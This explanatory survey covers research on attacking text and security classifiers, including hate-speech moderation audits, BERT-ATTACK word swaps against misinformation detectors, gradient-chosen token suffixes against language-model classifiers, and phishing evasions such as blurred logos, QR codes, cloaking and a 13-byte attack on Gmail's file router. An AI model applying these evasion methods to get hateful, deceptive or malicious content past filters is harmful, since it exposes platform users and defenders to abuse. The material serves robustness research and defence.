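Four years later, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran a larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft and to Perspective. They used existing collections of labelled texts instead of sentences written for the purpose. Two of these were Civil Comments, where the comments are fairly long and the abuse is mostly explicit, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), where the prejudice is often implied.

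| Service | Civil Comments, hate missed | Civil Comments, harmless texts flagged | SBIC, hate missed | SBIC, harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |

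Every service missed more hate when it was implied. Part of the problem is the cut-off score above which a text is flagged. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written texts, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, so it usually gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones, and a lower cut-off would have caught much more hate. Customers choose their own cut-off, and Hartmann and colleagues want the companies to advise them better on choosing it.

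Hartmann and colleagues also ran an invariance test, in CheckList's terms. They replaced a word for a minority in a sentence with the corresponding word for the majority and compared the two sentences' hate scores. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data may explain this. In HateXplain, another of the collections, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities as hate speech. A model that learns from such data can do well by reacting to the word alone.

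They then read 928 harmless texts that a service had flagged and 1,086 hateful ones that a service had missed. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Negation accounted for at most 5% of either kind of error, although it had been one of the worst failures in HateCheck. These results are compatible because HateCheck measures how often a model fails on sentences that contain a negation, while the audit measures the share of all failures that involve one. A service could get every harmless negation wrong and still make few such errors, because people seldom write "No Muslim deserves to die". Functional tests are good at showing that a fault exists, but they don't measure how many users will run into it.

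Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with the collection's label, or couldn't decide, in 11% to 30% of the cases they read, depending on the service and the kind of error, so the audit may have counted some correct classifications as errors. The results also describe the services as they were in 2024. Most of the companies don't disclose which version of a model a customer is using, so anyone who relies on these services today would have to run the tests again.

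### Why a small change to a text is hard to define

None of these tests searches for the worst case the way AutoAttack does for images. Such a search needs a limit on how much the input may change, and text has no equivalent of the faint noise that leaves a picture recognisable. Gradients are also less useful for text, because they may point to a position in the model's internal space that doesn't correspond to any word.

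The number of changed letters doesn't show whether an edit preserves a sentence's meaning. Changing "The food is good" to "The food is not good" adds four characters and reverses the meaning, while changing it to "We enjoyed our meal" replaces nearly every letter and roughly keeps the meaning. Testers who set a fixed limit on edits have to guess how many words can change before the correct label does.

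BODEGA, a benchmark for misinformation classifiers that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, introduced, sets no limit and grades each altered text instead. It has four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each:

- *Hyperpartisan news*: decide from the writing whether an article comes from a strongly biased outlet.
- *Propaganda*: decide whether a sentence uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving.
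- *Fact checking*: decide whether a passage from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.
- *Rumours*: decide whether a Twitter thread began with a rumour.

The attacker sees the classifier's confidence but not its parameters. One of the strongest attacks, BERT-ATTACK, hides each word in turn to find which ones the classifier depends on. It then uses a language model to suggest other words that would fit there and tries them until the classifier's label changes. One classifier labelled a sentence starting "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After 26 attempts, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier labelled the sentence as not propaganda.

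The score for each altered text is a product of three numbers:

score = C × S × (1 − d / n)

C is 1 if the classifier changed its answer and 0 if it didn't. S is a language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much of the meaning survived. The last factor measures how similar the spelling is, where d is the number of characters added, removed or replaced and n is the length of the longer text. For "The food is good" and "The food is not good", d is 4 and n is 20, so the spelling factor is 0.8, and S has to be low for the score to reflect the reversed meaning.

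The benchmark averages these scores over all texts. On fact checking, BERT-ATTACK changed the classifier's answer for 83% of texts. Those texts averaged 0.72 for similarity to the original in meaning and 0.95 in spelling, which gives a score of 0.57. An attack that paraphrases whole texts changed the answer for 82% of news articles but scored 0.00, because it kept almost nothing of the original articles.

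BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 76 queries for a propaganda sentence, 153 for a fact-checking text and about 900 for a rumour thread or news article. Another attack used 2,605 queries per rumour thread. Few spreaders of false news could submit one article 900 times unnoticed, and Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms reveal almost nothing about their moderation, let alone a confidence score. An attacker could get around both obstacles by training a copy of the classifier on similar data and testing the attack on the copy.

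### How many altered texts people reject

BODEGA's score depends on a program's estimate of whether the meaning survived, so Przybyła and colleagues checked some of the results by hand. They took the 20 highest-scoring altered texts from each task, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against the weakest classifier, and judged that 17.5% had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. None of the propaganda sentences had this problem, but eight of the 20 rumour threads did. In one fact-checking text, the attack changed a film's release year from 1986 to 1987. This made the claim false, so the classifier was right to change its answer, but BODEGA counted it as a successful attack.

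These were the best-scoring texts, and ordinary ones are probably worse. Attacks can also score higher by changing the wording more freely. For a public contest based on BODEGA, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, let BERT-ATTACK try twice as many replacement words, including some further from the original meaning. Against BERT on propaganda sentences, the success rate rose from 69% to 80% and the overall score from 0.43 to 0.49, while the automatic estimate of preserved meaning fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

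In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked altered texts on a larger scale. They ran 14 attack methods on standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, and showed each altered text to five annotators. At least four annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the texts. The rest had changed meaning or confused people as well. By comparison, at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences that Röttger and colleagues wrote for HateCheck.

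The attacks produce so many bad texts because they keep whatever changes the classifier's answer, and changing the text's meaning is one of the easiest ways to do that. A success rate that nobody has checked by hand can therefore overstate a text classifier's weakness several times over. In image tests, the more common mistake is using a weak attack, which makes the model look better than it is.

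Models can still do badly when people have checked the test texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept only texts whose labels people agreed on, yet ELECTRA, a strong language model at the time, averaged 41.7 on the altered tasks, down from 93.2 on the ordinary ones. The attacks selected texts that fool similar models, so the lower score measures performance on hard cases, not on typical text.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

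Larger image models were clearly more robust in the comparison of 36 classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues expected something similar for text and compared BERT with Google's much larger Gemma models. The table gives the score of the best attack on each model, so a lower score means a more robust classifier. In the first pair of columns, the attacker starts only from misinformation that the classifier has correctly flagged and tries to get it past the classifier. In the second pair, any change in the classifier's answer counts as a success.

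| Task | BERT, flagged texts | Gemma 7B, flagged texts | BERT, any change | Gemma 7B, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact checking | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones, highlighting fact checking, where the attack on Gemma scored 27% higher. The first pair of columns supports this conclusion in three of the four tasks. In the second pair, Gemma is ahead in two tasks, slightly behind in one and about level in the other. With only one model of each kind and about 400 texts per task, it is safer to conclude that size didn't reliably help.

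*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, came to the same conclusion. It tested classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), on tasks that included detecting spam and judging film reviews. The main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds them to the end of the text. This usually leaves the correct label unchanged, since a spam email with some gibberish at the end is still spam, and the team checked a sample by hand.

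On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews, but not on spam.

Adversarial training was far more dependable. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts to the training pool, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round took more. For a model of any given size, an attacker could cancel out a doubling of the defender's training by less than doubling the computation spent on the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as the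 models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually reverse.

Some of these results changed between versions of the study. For the first, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), the team trained Pythia models of up to 909 million parameters on texts ending in random tokens, then tested them with the stronger gradient attack. Models with more than 100 million parameters resisted it much better than smaller ones, and the team suggested that this transfer from a weak attack to a stronger one might emerge with scale. The later version, which tested models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, found instead that small models gained more than large ones from training on the weak attack.

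The later version also tested attacks that put the tokens elsewhere in the text. Among models trained against tokens at the end, the larger ones kept most of their protection when the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through, but no model of any size was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning. A company that trained and tested its spam filter only with tokens at the end would see a very low failure rate, but a spammer could undo much of that protection by moving the same kind of gibberish to the first line.

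## Phishing detectors and the evasions attackers use

Phishers and spammers try to evade classifiers every day, so their methods can show whether laboratory tests cover the right failures. The best-known comparison, the phishing study that NIST cites, found little overlap between real attacks and laboratory ones, because the attackers made simple edits and apparently used no gradients.

### Nine thousand uncertain pages

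Because phishing pages imitate trusted sites, some detectors compare a screenshot of each page with the real pages of the brands they protect. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector does this. It passes pages that belong to the brand. It labels any other page as phishing if it has high confidence that the page imitates a brand, and as an unrelated site if its confidence is low. Pages in between go into a queue for security staff to check by hand.

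In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied what real attackers do, using a queue of web pages that a phishing detector was uncertain about. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its working detector, which had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. NIST gives a smaller figure of 4,600 for this study, perhaps because it leaves out part of the queue.

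The vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. This is distribution shift, which can happen without a skilled attacker. From a small subset of the rest, the team collected 100 pages that seemed to contain deliberate evasions. Two researchers then tried to infer each attacker's method. Yuan, Hao and colleagues reprint their counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024).

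| Apparent evasion | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several methods. Of the 147, 100 involve the company's logo or name, which people can often recognise even when it looks wrong.

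The 100 pages don't show how common evasion is, because the team examined only part of the queue closely. Draganovic and colleagues describe all 9,000 pages as evasions, which is fair in that the detector didn't block them automatically, but most were only unfamiliar to it.

### Why attackers choose cheap methods

Apruzzese and colleagues explain these results by arguing that attackers pick the easiest method that works, and blurring a logo requires no access to the model or knowledge of machine learning. They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on attack algorithms.

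Research papers usually compare attacks by the number of queries they need, and by that measure the winners' attack would be more efficient. An attacker short on time might prefer the other one. Submission times are only a rough guide to effort, though, since a team can also finish last because it started late.

The model is also only one part of the system an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including the repeated probing that black-box attacks rely on. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Facebook's response combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not know what triggered it.

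Two other studies support parts of this argument. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services than earlier papers suggested, with their reported success rates of over 95% using fewer than 1,000 queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query, and considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the practical threat.

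Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks and defences by all the resources they require, including people's time. They reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none of them counted human effort. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, though such defences would count as broken under the adaptive tests that Carlini, Tramèr and others use.

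### Attacks that nobody noticed

The study's title is stronger than its evidence. Its presentation ends with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)." People can see a blurred logo in a screenshot but not faint optimised noise. The queue also leaves out any page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

The inferred evasion methods are also uncertain because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, only the attackers could confirm them. A blurred logo may be an attempt to fool the detector, or the phisher may just have copied a small image badly.

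Employee reports also show some of what filters miss, but they have similar gaps. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied five companies that together receive over 60 million emails a month (*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*). Commercial filters remove 17% of these as malicious or spam. Employees report about 14,000 of the delivered messages each month, and experts confirm that around 500 of those are malicious.

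A set of 5,181 malicious emails collected from January to October 2024 had passed every filter. Half contained no link or other web content, so an image classifier had no page to examine. Another 1,551 led to live pages with fake login forms. Many of the evasions did not depend on how a page looks. Attackers put links in QR codes, which employees scan with personal phones outside the company's defences. They also registered web addresses a median of 24 days before the email arrived, probably because filters distrust new addresses.

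Of the 1,551 emails, 73% led to imitations of the companies' own login pages. Boulila and colleagues suggest that attackers may design targeted emails carefully enough to pass the filters, or that employees may be better at spotting a fake version of a page they use every day. If the second explanation is right, imitations of other brands are more common than the reports suggest, though nobody knows how many malicious emails went unreported.

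### Gmail's file router

A gradient attack was the easy option against at least one deployed system. Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A fast scan looks for known signs of malware, a router identifies the file's type, and a scanner for that type examines it closely. Part of the routing relied on Magika, a neural network that Google had open-sourced.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, the model Gmail used to route files to malware scanners, so that malicious files would go to the wrong scanner. Gmail's copy had the same parameters as the public version, which allowed a white-box attack. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. That figure measures misrouting, but a smaller proof of concept showed that files could get past the whole system. The team had Gmail's permission and sent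 malware only to themselves.

Nasr and colleagues argue that this was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner usually is. Their result fits Apruzzese and colleagues' economic argument, because publishing the parameters had made a gradient attack easy. But it contradicts the idea that defenders can ignore such attacks. The attackers were researchers, and they agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to harm a production system.

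Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence, which Google has deployed. Even an attacker with large resources now needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers aimed to make the attack difficult enough that the router would no longer be the weakest part of the system, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

### What an altered page or file has to keep

Image tests keep changes small so that people still recognise the picture. A malicious file can be changed by any amount as long as it still does its harm, so a working file with 1,000 changed bytes is as dangerous as one with 10. Nasr and colleagues therefore count changed bytes to compare how hard attacks are, not to decide whether an attack is valid.

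An altered program or web page must still work, which rules out many laboratory attacks. Changing every value slightly, as PGD does to pixels, would usually leave a program that doesn't run. But attackers can also make changes that the limits on image attacks would forbid, such as completely rewriting the parts of a web page that a browser never displays.

Many security classifiers work on tables of features, such as the protocol and duration of a network connection. An attack designed for images might produce a connection that uses two protocols at once. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a testing tool that offers attacks which respect such rules. It also gives less weight to successes from implausible records. If T is the largest change the tool treats as plausible and a record exceeds it by x, the success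 counts as

1 − 0.9 · x / T

for x up to T, and as less than 0.1 beyond that. With T = 10, a successful attack at a distance of 15 counts as 0.55. Impossible records receive an extra penalty once they exceed the threshold.

Discounting impossible records makes sense because no attacker could send them, but discounting large changes is harder to justify for security, since an attacker doesn't care how much a record has changed if the intrusion still works. A team that relied on the adjusted score might underrate a crude attack that is easy to carry out.

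A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. Yuan and colleagues altered phishing pages in four ways that got past a detector they had built. They then tested 470 people, half of whom judged ordinary phishing pages and half altered ones. People recognised 85% of the altered pages with typos as phishing, compared with 51% of the ordinary pages. For pages with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background, the figure was between 50% and 56%, so these changes fooled the detector while making people hardly more likely to recognise the phishing.

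Only 3 of the 89 answers the researchers analysed for these pages mentioned the new background, although it covered much more of the page than any image perturbation budget would allow. Testers who allow only faint changes would never try such a background.

People recognised 63% of the evasive pages taken from Apruzzese and colleagues' collection, so some of the attackers' changes may have made their pages less convincing. The comparison with ordinary phishing pages is imperfect because the evasive pages imitated 8 brands and the ordinary ones 15. Participants also knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants the topic, and found that some evasive pages fooled nearly everyone while others were easy to spot.

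### Laboratory scores and field results

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven published detectors on real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They retrained the detectors to know the same brands, and all seven did worse than their original papers reported. The table gives results for six of them. "Known brands" are the 110 brands the detectors had learned, and "all brands" covers 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. The false alarm figures come from tests on 2,500 snapshots of 100 legitimate sites.

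| Detector | Phishing caught, known brands | Phishing caught, all brands | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo seems to do best across all brands, but it also flags nearly every legitimate page. The three detectors that rely most on logos (Phishpedia, Involution and PhishIntention) lose 13 to 18 points on brands they haven't learned. Much of the remaining loss comes from old data. Adding 103 images to a reference list of 3,064 logos raised Phishpedia's detection rate on known brands from 74.5% to 88.0%. The detector had been failing on logos that companies had redesigned, so an attack suite would not have revealed the problem.

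Ji and colleagues also examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had removed or recoloured logos, and some had imitated harmless ones. Others had exploited the detector's design, for example by leaving out the login form. PhishIntention checks for a request for login details, which helps it avoid false alarms, but 2,155 of 4,190 phishing pages in a smaller sample had none. When the team altered logos, visible changes could badly weaken the logo-based detectors, as could gradient-optimised noise, so attackers did not need the noise to exploit this weakness.

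Some detectors keep most of their performance in the field. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes one that needs no list of brands. Its training data was nearly five years old, but its performance fell by only about 10% on 6,000 new websites, half of them phishing pages active in January 2026. But the phishing pages came from a public list, so someone had already identified them.

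All of these tests assume that the detector receives the page. Phishing sites often try to recognise automated visitors and show them something harmless or nothing, a practice called cloaking. In a two-week pilot reported in *TraceScope* (2026), 18 of 71 live web addresses blocked the crawlers that collected pages for the comparison detectors. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports that when scanners can't reach the content, two image-based detectors get F1 scores of 0.023 and 0.000, where 1 is perfect. Its own system examines the servers behind a page and scores 0.994 on such cases, partly because it treats blocking as a warning sign.

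Robust accuracy doesn't account for cloaking, because it covers only pictures that the classifier has already received. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier studies of phishing detectors tested individual neural networks, and that none tested a detector end to end in a practical setting. Ji and colleagues' large field dataset probably leaves out many cloaked pages. Their crawler couldn't reach 61% of the reported addresses, which they attribute to dead servers and network errors, though some of the sites may have been blocking it.

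Nobody seems to have directly measured how well a phishing detector's robustness in the laboratory predicts its performance in the field. Ji and colleagues compared detectors on real pages and then attacked the detectors, but they made all the attack pages themselves. A direct test would rank many detectors by robust accuracy and check whether the ranking held for later phishing pages, much as Taori and colleagues did with corruptions and natural changes to photographs.

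### What happens when tools get cheaper

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use to set up fake sites. Most used simple, predictable mechanisms, and their evasion techniques had hardly changed over the years.

Some phishing kits now automatically build a page with the right branding for each victim. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) describes LogoKit, which reads the victim's email address from the link, fetches the employer's logo and takes a live screenshot of the employer's real website. The attacker doesn't need to alter the logo, because a small employer is unlikely to be on a detector's list of brands. The performance losses that Ji and colleagues measured on unknown brands suggest that such pages could get past many logo-based detectors.

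AI could also change the costs on which Apruzzese and colleagues' argument depends. Their poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Coding agents are good at building tools, and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* broke some published defences in 2025 for a few dollars each. Those agents had the defence's source code, which phishers usually lack, but deployed models are sometimes public, as with Gmail's router.

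No field study seems to have documented AI-made evasions of a deployed phishing or malware detector. Such evasions would be hard to recognise, because a screenshot of a page with a blurred logo doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent chose to blur it.
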